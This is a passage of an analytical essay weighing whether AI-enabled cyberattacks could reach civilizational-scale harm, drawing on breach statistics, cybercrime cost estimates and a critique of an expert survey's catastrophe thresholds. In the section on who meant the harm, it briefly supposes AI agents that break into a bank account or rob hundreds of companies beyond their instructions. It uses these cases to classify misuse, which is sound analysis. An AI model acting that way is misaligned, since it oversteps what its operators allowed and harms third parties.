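On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI makes attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, the attacks exploit old weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, though the agency warns that stealthier tools may follow.

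Japan has more precise figures, because companies there must report personal data leaks to the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering them. The monthly numbers below come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a statistical note on recent leaks through unauthorized access.

| Month of 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
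| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The regulator received reports about five times as fast in the first half of October as in September. In those 16 days it received two-thirds as many as in the whole previous financial year.

Part of the jump may be double counting. If a company gives its customers' data to a contractor and somebody breaks into the contractor's systems, both may report the leak, so one attack on a contractor with hundreds of clients could produce hundreds of reports. However, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, which lowers the count, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). AI's part in the rise is also uncertain. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article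 by the staff of Nippon.com, attributes many of the breaches to AI tools but gives no number.

Most of the leaks were small. Of the 633 October reports that gave a size, 588 involved 100,000 people or fewer, and four involved more than 10 million. The total for the leaks since April is about 260 million people, twice the population of Japan, because people are counted once for each leak.

People have been finding software flaws much faster than attackers use them. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 per cent or so. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports that attackers began to exploit 495 flaws between January and June. That was also 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per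 cent a year earlier. Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because the number of exploited flaws rises with the total even if the share stays steady. At 1.4 per cent of 100,222, it is about 1,400. If the firm calculated both shares in the same way, attackers exploited about 80 new flaws a month until June and about 200 a month after that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

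The share also doesn't measure the number of victims, since attackers can use one old flaw against thousands of companies. This may explain why Martin (2026) could report on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in new flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise in attacks.

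### What cybercrime costs

Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Many come from companies that sell protection and have a commercial reason to choose large numbers. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviews 27 estimates and then builds its own. It scales up a British government survey of businesses and an American academic survey of individuals to the whole world, then adds global spending on computer security. Such surveys also capture losses that victims never report to the police.

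The total is about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose or spend about $200 billion because of attacks, and extra spending on defense comes to about $100 billion. The researchers are 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They leave out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security, which are harder to measure. For poorer countries, they assume the same ratio of losses to national income as in Britain or the United States.

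They use the total to calculate how much damage AI would have to add to be catastrophic by some AI companies' standards. A 20 per cent rise would add $100 billion a year. Criminals might cause that increase through ordinary gains in efficiency, without any new kind of attack. But the 20 per cent figure depends on the middle of a very wide interval.

| Yearly cost today | What a 20% rise adds | Rise needed to add $100 billion |
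|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (low end) | $20 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion (central estimate) | $100 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion (high end) | $200 billion | 10% |

If cybercrime now does $100 billion in damage, the low estimate, AI would have to double it to add another $100 billion. At the high estimate of $1 trillion, a 10% increase would be enough. Nobody could observe an extra $100 billion directly, because it is small compared with the $900 billion range between the estimates, and definitions of cybercrime change from year to year. AI also helps defenders, so it might reduce the damage overall.

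An extra $100 billion in losses spread over millions of thefts would not meet the threshold in a law such as SB 53, which counts each incident separately. The GovAI researchers suggest that the European Union's code of practice may be broader. It requires companies to assess whether a model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which could include many smaller attacks that AI has made possible.

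### Worms and blackouts

A single cyberattack would have to be far worse than any so far to matter at Bostrom's scale. The most damaging on record are probably WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread around the world in 2017 and locked up or destroyed data. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI report, estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

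WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off-switch that stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers tried to confine the damage to Ukraine, though the worm also did severe harm elsewhere. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of either worm might have cost about $100 billion.

They argue that by far the hardest step in making such a worm is developing an unusually powerful way to exploit a flaw in widely used software. The people behind the two worms did not have to do this, because they used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked. Both attacks came within two months of the leak. There seems to be no shortage of people willing to release worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly did so, and some of their worms infected tens of millions of computers. Better security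 then put such attacks beyond the reach of most individuals, and states have carried out the recent large ones.

To estimate how much AI might change this, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). In one scenario, AI stopped improving. In the other, AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop such a tool with three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the models without safeguards. The median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second scenario. Median expected damage from all worms that year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

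Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable moderately skilled hackers are. Halstead and Righetti treat the results only as a guide to the order of magnitude. The estimates are also conditional on the capability spreading, and do not cover how likely that is.

In the survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, the median expert expected the capability to arrive in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a dramatic improvement in this kind of work in 2026. When they wrote, nobody had publicly released a model of that level without strong safeguards, so they did not think their condition had been met. This fits the NCSC's finding that AI tools gave the attackers in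 the autumn attacks nothing a typical attacker could not already get.

An attack on a power grid could also cause $100 billion in damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause that much damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, at about $140 each, and roughly 10,000 times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused. One ten-thousandth of that total is 70,000 person-days, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

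Coordination would be the hardest part, because attackers would need many different skills at once, against dozens or hundreds of targets, and no single tool would be enough. The report also concludes that an AI system able to guide less skilled people through all this would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside active conflict. According to the report, grid attacks that do $10 billion of damage are much easier, and that amount is a more useful threshold for requiring safeguards.

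### What AI adds

The obstacle that makes a very large grid attack unlikely may not last. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, published in July by the research institute RAND, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had the broad and sustained effects that theorists have long predicted. Attackers can't confidently predict the effects of an attack, secrecy rules complicate their work, and there are never enough experts to run sophisticated operations at scale. The shortage of experts has limited attackers most, and he expects AI agents to relieve it. Agents could then do much of the coordinating that the GovAI grid report describes as the main barrier.

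Sulmeyer's argument is about what states could achieve in a conflict, and a strategic effect can fall far short of civilizational devastation. Crippling a country's ports for a month would be a strategic effect, but the harm would be tiny compared with losing half of world output for a decade. AI also doesn't obviously remove the fear of retaliation, so a state might become much more able to black out its rival without becoming more willing to do it.

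*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates AI's effect on more ordinary attacks. A team led by the research group SaferAI built nine models, each for a different kind of attack. The team estimated the four factors described earlier, from the number of attackers to the damage per success, first with little or no use of AI and then with AI that scored higher on two tests of hacking skill.

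For one model, nine human experts made the second set of estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight, language models simulated the experts. The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans about the chance of success, but often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers and the size of the damage. With 2025 AI systems, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine models. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help either beginners or experts more.

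The lack of a pattern matters for the Type-1 question because the danger would grow fastest if AI gave the most help to beginners attempting the most destructive attacks. But it is weak evidence, since most of the estimates came from simulated experts, the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and AI systems are much more capable now than in 2025.

### Measuring attacks against Bostrom's bar

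Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation is a loss of about $63 trillion a year for over a decade. To reach it, the annual cost of cybercrime would have to grow 126-fold from $500 billion, or 63-fold from $1 trillion, the high end of GovAI's interval. If the cost rose about fivefold from $500 billion, as reports to the Japanese regulator did in October, it would be $2.5 trillion a year, about one twenty-fifth of the threshold.

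The comparison is loose because much of the $500 billion cost of cybercrime does not reduce world output. Theft, like fraud, mostly transfers money. Spending on security software and on technicians who clean up after an attack counts toward GDP, even though companies would rather spend the money on something else.

GovAI's total leaves out other losses, such as the output of a factory that stands idle for a week, or the sales that may be lost for years when customers stop trusting online shops. Nobody knows whether the true effect on output is above or below $500 billion, but it would have to be far above to change the conclusion. If every dollar in the total came with ten dollars of lost output, the world would lose about $5 trillion a year, or 4 per cent of its output. That would be worse than 2020 and would happen every year, but it would still be only 8 per cent of the bar.

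Large single attacks do not change the arithmetic much. The table shows how many successful attacks a year it would take to destroy $63 trillion of output if the damage per attack stayed the same.

| Damage per success | Example | Successes needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | WannaCry | 63,000 |
| $10 billion | NotPetya | 6,300 |
| $100 billion | Worst-case worm, or a week's blackout for 100 million people | 630 |

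Even if each attack did $100 billion in damage, attackers would have to succeed about 12 times a week for over ten years. Earlier attacks would also make later ones harder. A worm cannot wipe a computer that another has already wiped, and after the first few disasters owners would hurry to fix the flaws or disconnect their machines.

Still, easy nukes count as a Type-1 vulnerability because the combined harm from many people acting alone would be devastating. Bostrom expects far more hackers than bombers, although extortion, ideology and curiosity can motivate both. In the formula for expected deaths, N × q × s × d, hacking has a high q and a low d. Suppose one adult in 10,000 were a malicious hacker, or 600,000 people. To reach the bar, each would have to destroy about $105 million of output every year. At present costs, each would account for about $830,000, much of it theft and defense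 spending.

AI would have to raise d a lot without lowering q. That seems unlikely if people choose how much harm they do, since few people who would lock up a company's files for ransom would also black out a continent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

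Attackers do not always control how much damage they do, however. NotPetya spread beyond the limits its makers had set, and a careless extortionist might release a worm that did a hundred times the damage he intended. Accidents like these could come from anyone willing to hack, a much larger group than those who want mass destruction. I think this is the best argument for putting cyberattacks in the Type-1 class, and it fails only because each accident would still do too little damage.

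Based on current figures, automated cyberattacks are not a Type-1 vulnerability. They don't fit Type-2b either, since that would require a large part of humanity to start hacking.

### Who meant the harm?

AI misuse requires no minimum amount of harm, so a cyberattack belongs in that class whenever a person uses an AI system to carry it out and intends harm. That covers both someone who steals a neighbor's photographs and a gang that closes a hospital. Some of the programs behind the autumn attacks were made for security testers, who break into a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Testers who use these programs this way aren't misusing them, because they don't intend harm.

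Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm. Taken literally, this definition also covers attacks that many people would defend, such as an invaded country's use of AI to disable the invader's railways. Someone counting incidents of misuse would have to decide whether to include acts of war.

The hard cases involve agents that attack without instruction. Suppose a small business asks an agent to collect its unpaid bills, and the agent breaks into a customer's bank account and takes the money. Nobody meant to steal, so this is a malfunction. If the owner knew the agent had done this before and used it again anyway, the owner was reckless, and the case falls into the gap between accident and misuse that Krueger criticizes. If a criminal tells an agent to rob one company and it goes on to rob 500 others, the attack is certainly misuse, but most of the damage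 was unintended.

Victims usually can't tell whether a criminal ordered an attack or an agent improvised it. A theft of customer data leaves the same traces either way, and the Japanese reports record unauthorized access but not anyone's instructions. A workable rule would be to classify each attack by what the person in charge asked for, and to note separately how far the agent went beyond it. Otherwise, as agents do more on their own, a growing share of attacks would drop out of the misuse figures without becoming any less harmful. SB 53 avoids part of the problem because its definition depends on whether a human supervised the attack, so an agent's unprompted attack can meet it more easily than one that a criminal directed throughout.

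### What would change the verdict

The Type-1 verdict depends partly on how many companies a single attack can reach, which could change. According to an MM Research Institute survey described in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026), fewer than ten breaches a month came through outside providers of services such as email distribution until the summer of 2026. In November there were 52, about a fifth of the 237 breaches of all kinds that the institute counted. On 13 November, one attack on Plaid's KARTE service led to leaks affecting about 2,200 companies.

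Those companies lost data, but presumably most of them kept operating. The answer would be different if a few providers came to run so much of the world's payments, shipping and electricity that one successful attack would stop them all. Attackers would then need a handful of successes instead of 630 a year, and a cyberattack would resemble Bostrom's moderately easy bio-doom, where one team is enough. Concentration also helps defenders, since a provider that fixes a flaw protects all its clients at once.

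Even if an attack spread through linked systems, it would meet Bostrom's economic bar only if recovery also failed, because the loss must last for more than a decade. Most damage to computers is temporary because owners can restore the data from copies or buy new machines, whereas a city destroyed by a nuclear explosion can't be restored that way. Recovery would fail if new attacks kept arriving before victims had recovered from the last ones.

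A simple model shows how often attacks would have to come. Suppose every company produces nothing while it recovers from an attack and works normally until the next one. The share of output lost is the recovery time divided by the recovery time plus the working time between attacks. A company that takes a week to recover and suffers a stoppage every two years loses about 1 per cent of its output. To lose more than half, it would have to spend longer recovering than working. If recovery took a month, the next attack would have to come within a month of each recovery, and this would have to happen to nearly every company in the world for more than ten years.

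Japan is nowhere near that. At October's rate, it would have about 19,000 reports a year, in a country with more than 3 million businesses, and most reports concern leaked data rather than stopped work. But two developments could bring the model's bad case closer. Attacks that physically damaged equipment would lengthen recovery, especially if the factories that make the spare parts had lost power too. A lasting advantage for attackers would shorten the time between attacks. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. If AI still helped attackers more after ten years of effort by defenders, the case for a Type-1 vulnerability would be much stronger.

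War could remove the restraint that now protects the largest targets, because a state that is already fighting has less to fear from retaliation. Its engineers may also have planned the attack for years. Enemies might strike power, water and hospitals together, when bombing or conscription had taken away the people who would normally repair them. This is also the most likely way for cyberattacks to kill on a large scale, and GovAI's estimate of the cost of cybercrime does not cover it. Such a war would fit Type-2a better than Type-1, since the attackers would be powerful states with ordinary strategic motives.

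A small group could still start a war. If a few extremists blacked out part of a nuclear-armed country during a crisis, and its government blamed a rival state, the retaliation might do far more damage than the blackout. The group would need only enough skill to cause $10 billion in damage, which is much easier than causing $100 billion, according to the GovAI grid report. How likely this is depends mostly on how quickly and accurately governments can tell who attacked them, and AI could make that easier or harder.

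## What happens to expert estimates when harms of every size share a category?

Expert estimates of the chance that AI misuse will cause a catastrophe can be close to certainty or close to zero, depending on what counts as a catastrophe. The definition matters most when a category combines common harms with very rare ones. Cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, while no biological attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of AI. Yet a large survey of experts published in June 2026 put cyberattacks and biological weapons in one category and reported a single probability for both.

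### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 finished all three rounds.

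Three of the 24 AI risks in the study concern malicious use: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and scams. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, and 93 in fraud and scams.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale describes ten kinds of harm at each level, and three of those kinds appear below.

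| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
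| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

The catastrophic level is extremely wide. A loss of $100 billion belongs there, and so does human extinction.

Under "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5). They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 per cent or more. In a second scenario, where companies and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for cyberattacks and weapons fell to 12 per cent, but all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent.

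That includes fraud and scams, a category that also covers blackmail, plagiarism and fake sexual images. It is hard to see how these could kill a million people in five years, so most of the 5 per cent must come from lost money or damage to society.

### One disaster or five years of small losses?

According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, the experts had to judge "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years. If several kinds of harm were possible, they had to use the highest level. This wording covers both a single disaster that costs $100 billion and a million thefts of $100,000 each.

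Some experts clearly added up the small losses. One divided $100 billion by five and wrote that AI financial scams already exceed the threshold of "$20b per year". Another comment makes the same claim about cyberattacks that involve AI. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written both, but the researchers published comments partly because they reflected views that several experts held.

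The claim about scams could well be right. The Centre for the Governance of AI estimates that individuals lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime, so scams would pass the threshold if AI played a part in a tenth of those losses. Cybercrime as a whole would pass it if AI played a part in only 4 per cent of the total cost. An expert who reads the question this way is reporting on current crime rather than forecasting a catastrophe.

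Other experts had single incidents in mind. One, also writing about fraud, described a scammer using AI tools to target someone with privileged access to critical infrastructure, which could cause failures at hospitals or in the electric grid. That expert gave severe harm a 5 per cent chance. The two experts answered the same question about the same category but estimated different things.

Adding up losses also produces odd results outside crime. An expert on inequality pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as "catastrophic" even if society as a whole was flourishing.

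After a pilot test, the researchers raised the threshold for "catastrophic" harm from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap in the scale, since a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic", and one expert asked which to choose.

It was also unclear whether experts should count all harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that AI adds. One expert asked whether the scale measured absolute harm or a contrast with a world without AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post by one of the study's lead researchers, asks how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. He suggests that if they would hardly change, AI may have become associated with the risks without increasing them.

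The published figures are averages, which makes differences in interpretation hard to see. Suppose that 17 of the 84 experts on cyberattacks and weapons put 90 points on catastrophe because they thought ordinary crime would pass the threshold, and the other 67 put 3.5 points on it. The average would be 21 points, although nobody gave a figure near 21, and the median would be 3.5. This example is invented, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes. Their data are public, so anyone can check how the real answers were distributed.

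A few confident answers could also keep the average estimate for fraud above 5 per cent. If 5 of the 93 experts were certain that scams would cost $100 billion over five years, the average would be 5.4 per cent even if everyone else answered zero. Safeguards would barely change such answers. One expert wrote that even sophisticated and expensive measures were unlikely to bring the cost of scams below the threshold in time.

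### Why forecasting tournaments gave far lower numbers

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the probability of future events and try to persuade one another. The tournaments used a much higher bar for catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, nearly a tenth of humanity and about two-thirds of Bostrom's threshold. Participants put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The Delphi figure of 21 per cent is 60 to 2,100 times as high.

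Part of this gap comes from who answered. Domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and they rated only the dangers they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that all of this may have raised the estimates.

The tournaments give a rough idea of how much the choice of forecasters matters. Their highest estimate is 35 times their lowest, although the harm thresholds were similarly high. If that whole spread comes from the difference between experts and superforecasters, choosing experts raises an estimate about 35-fold. The remaining factor of 60 must then have other causes, such as the Delphi study's lower threshold, wider range of harms or later date, or a panel even more worried than the tournament experts.

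The lower death toll could account for that factor by itself. Going from 1 million deaths to 800 million is almost three tenfold increases. If the chance of an event fell fourfold with each one, it would fall about 56-fold in all. Nobody knows whether the chance falls that fast, but the assumption is not extreme.

The money threshold is lower still. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates $100 billion with about 12,000 deaths, which would make the catastrophic threshold for financial loss roughly 80 times lower than the one for deaths.

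Two other comparisons suggest that thresholds strongly affect estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree to within a factor of ten with estimates from forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than 800 million deaths. A factor of ten allows wide disagreement, since a forecast of 3 per cent would fall within it, but the tournament estimates fall far outside it.

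The epidemic forecasts described earlier are also well below 21 per cent. The median expert's yearly rates, 0.3 per cent at baseline and 1.5 per cent with more capable AI, come to about 1.5 and 7 per cent over five years. The Delphi category also includes nuclear and autonomous weapons, but its death threshold is ten times the 100,000 used in those forecasts. Epidemics therefore probably account for only a small part of the 21 per cent, unless the Delphi experts were much more pessimistic about them. Comparing a median with an average exaggerates the difference somewhat.

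On this evidence, the threshold and the range of harms probably explain more of the gap than the choice of experts does. This estimate is rough because no group answered both questions. Asking the same people about $100 billion in total losses, a single event that kills a million, and a single event that kills 800 million would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### Three sources of harm

A simple example shows how far wording alone can move the answer. Suppose that AI misuse has three sources of serious harm over the next five years. All the figures are invented:

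- Fraud is certain to add $150 billion in small losses.
- A computer worm has a 2 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage.
- An engineered pathogen has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing 1 million people and a 0.05 per cent chance of killing 800 million.

If a "misuse catastrophe" means that all misuse together causes at least $100 billion in losses or 1 million deaths, the probability is 100 per cent, because fraud alone is enough. If it means a single event of that size, the probability is about 2.5 per cent, since only the worm and the pathogen qualify (1 − 0.98 × 0.9945). If it means a single event that kills at least 800 million people, the probability is 0.05 per cent. Three forecasters who agree on every fact in the example could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of up to 2,000 because they define the term differently.

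The wording also affects which safeguards seem to work. The table compares a measure that halves fraud, one that makes the worm half as likely, and one that makes the pathogen a tenth as likely.

| What counts | No new measure | Fraud halved | Worm half as likely | Pathogen a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of $100 billion or 1 million deaths | 100% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| One event of $100 billion or 1 million deaths | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
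| One event of at least 1 million deaths | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.055% |
| One event of at least 800 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Expected deaths | 405,000 | 405,000 | 405,000 | 40,500 |

Judged by the total, the fraud measure looks very effective and the pathogen measure seems to achieve nothing, although it saves 364,500 lives on average. Counting single events is better but still misleading. Halving the worm's likelihood lowers the probability more than cutting the pathogen's likelihood by 90% does, but it saves only $1 billion on average and no lives.

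Someone who took the 100 per cent as the chance of mass death would overstate that chance by a factor of about 180, since it is 0.55 per cent in the example. Someone else, on learning that the 100 per cent was due to fraud, might dismiss the whole estimate, including the risk from a pathogen that kills 405,000 people on average.

This overstatement has already appeared in the press. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will either become dangerously good at making weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The article later lists the other criteria for a catastrophe, including $100 billion in financial loss, but it describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event", although the question put to the experts did not require the harm to come from an event.

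### What an average severity score hides

The researchers also rank the risks by average severity, which loses information in a different way. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the levels count as 1 to 5 and the score is their average, weighted by the points the experts gave each level. In its example, the experts give 20 per cent to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic, for a score of 2.55.

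Another risk could also score 2.55 with no chance of catastrophe, if the experts gave 15 per cent to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 40 to substantial and 15 to severe. The score gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor, although the first can mean hundreds of thousands more deaths and the second a few more injuries.

In the real results too, categories with similar average severity can have different chances of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between AI developers, and cyberattacks and weapons all have an average severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5, 16.6 and 21.0 per cent. False information has a similar average severity, 3.44, but its chance of catastrophe is only 12.8 per cent.

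Totaling expected harm in dollars avoids this problem, but the result depends on the value assigned to a life. The Delphi scale treats 1 million deaths and $100 billion as the same level, which implies $100,000 per death. At that rate, the pathogen's 405,000 expected deaths equal about $40 billion, much less than the $150 billion lost to fraud. At the bioterrorism paper's rate of roughly $8 million per death, they equal $3.2 trillion, more than 20 times the losses from fraud.

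### The case for a shared scale

Saeri and colleagues list many of these weaknesses themselves. They describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. They use 10 per cent only as a reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below it. They also note that experts may have focused on the harms that are easiest to measure, such as financial losses, and that harms listed at the same level may not be equally bad. For example, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

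They also warn against combining the 24 percentages. The risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent, but that calculation doesn't apply to overlapping risks. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats the warning against adding up these figures.

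There is still a good case for a shared scale. Governments and companies have limited money and attention, so they need to compare harms as different as biological weapons, discrimination and job losses. With separate scales, they would have to guess how to weigh one against another. A count of deaths would miss the collapse of democracy. The researchers based their scale on two existing frameworks and tested it on six experts, who explained their thinking aloud as they answered. The researchers asked the experts to assign points to every level instead of giving a single best guess, which recorded much more of each expert's uncertainty.

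The ranking of risks may be sounder than the percentages. In a separate question, all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, without using the severity scale. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, so their high rank does not depend on where the scale puts $100 billion. The two rankings were far from identical, however, with overreliance on AI eighth in concern but twentieth in severity.

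The percentages matter more when the researchers compare them with safety rules in other industries. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that regulators would treat a 10 per cent risk as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. But those industries usually set limits for a specific outcome. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the US aviation regulator requires that failures preventing a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If the rule also counted lost luggage whenever its total cost passed a certain sum, the industry might break the rule every year even if no plane crashed.

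Even so, Thompson's conclusion may be right. In the invented example, most people would still find a 0.55 per cent chance of at least a million deaths in five years far too high to tolerate. That number supports strong safeguards more clearly than a percentage that may include scams.

### Reporting several sizes of harm

It is better to report such estimates as exceedance probabilities, the chances that harm in a given period will exceed each of several stated amounts. These probabilities, plotted from small amounts to very large ones, form an exceedance curve. The curve never rises as the amount grows, because any event that kills more than 10 million people also kills more than 1 million.

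The Delphi answers contain a rough version of this curve. In the example with a score of 2.55, the chance of catastrophic harm is 5 per cent, of severe harm or worse 20 per cent, and of substantial harm or worse 50 per cent. The scale has no divisions above 1 million deaths, where the most important differences between catastrophes lie, and it does not separate single events from totals. The table makes both distinctions for the invented example. It counts harm of at least the stated size and leaves out the economic cost of an epidemic.

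| Harm of at least | In one event | In total over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2% | 100% |
| $200 billion | 0% | 2% |
| 1 million deaths | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 800 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1.25 billion deaths (Bostrom's bar) | 0% | 0% |

The columns show that the certain harm is financial and spread over many incidents, and that the deaths come from rare single events. A lawmaker who wants a per-incident threshold can use the middle column, and one who prefers a cumulative threshold can use the last. They don't need to agree on what "catastrophe" means or on the value of a life.

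The expected number of deaths is the area under the curve for deaths. Between zero and 1 million deaths, the curve is at a probability of 0.55 per cent, which contributes 5,500 expected deaths. Between 1 million and 800 million it is at 0.05 per cent, which contributes 399,500. The total is 405,000, and nearly 99 per cent of it comes from the second range, which the Delphi scale does not divide.

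*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* already recommends something close to this. It aims to support claims such as an "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", which is one point on an exceedance curve for yearly totals. Analysts simulate a year's damage many times, varying the factors described earlier. If the damage exceeds $100 billion in 2,000 out of 100,000 simulated years, the exceedance probability is 2 per cent. Repeating the count for other amounts produces the rest of the curve. The paper does not claim that its method works for more diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labor market.

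Experts would have to do more work to estimate exceedance probabilities. Saeri and colleagues explain that dividing the risks more finely would have been too much for a study that already required so many ratings. But they could limit the extra questions to the three kinds of malicious use. Asking about single events and totals separately would add 15 numbers to each scenario, five for each kind. The question would also have to specify whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm AI adds.

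Very small probabilities are a harder problem. An expert who thinks a disaster is extremely unlikely might write 1 per cent because it feels small. In the example, rounding 0.05 per cent up to 1 per cent would raise the expected deaths from an 800-million-death pathogen from 400,000 to 8 million. Experience would do little to correct the mistake. Experts can use fraud records to check within a few years whether a forecast of $150 billion was about right, but an event with a 0.05 per cent chance every five years happens on average once in 10,000 years.

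## Can frequent small attacks show how likely a very large one is?

Frequent small attacks can show how likely a very large one is, but only if the same process produces both. Earthquakes are the standard example. Their number falls in a regular way as size increases, so seismologists can use the many small ones to estimate how often a large one will strike. According to *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), the physical processes behind small and large quakes are fundamentally the same. If the same were true of AI misuse, there would be a good statistical reason to keep harms of every size in one category.

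### The power law

The pattern in earthquakes is a power law. If m is the smallest size that researchers count, the chance that an attack is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a).

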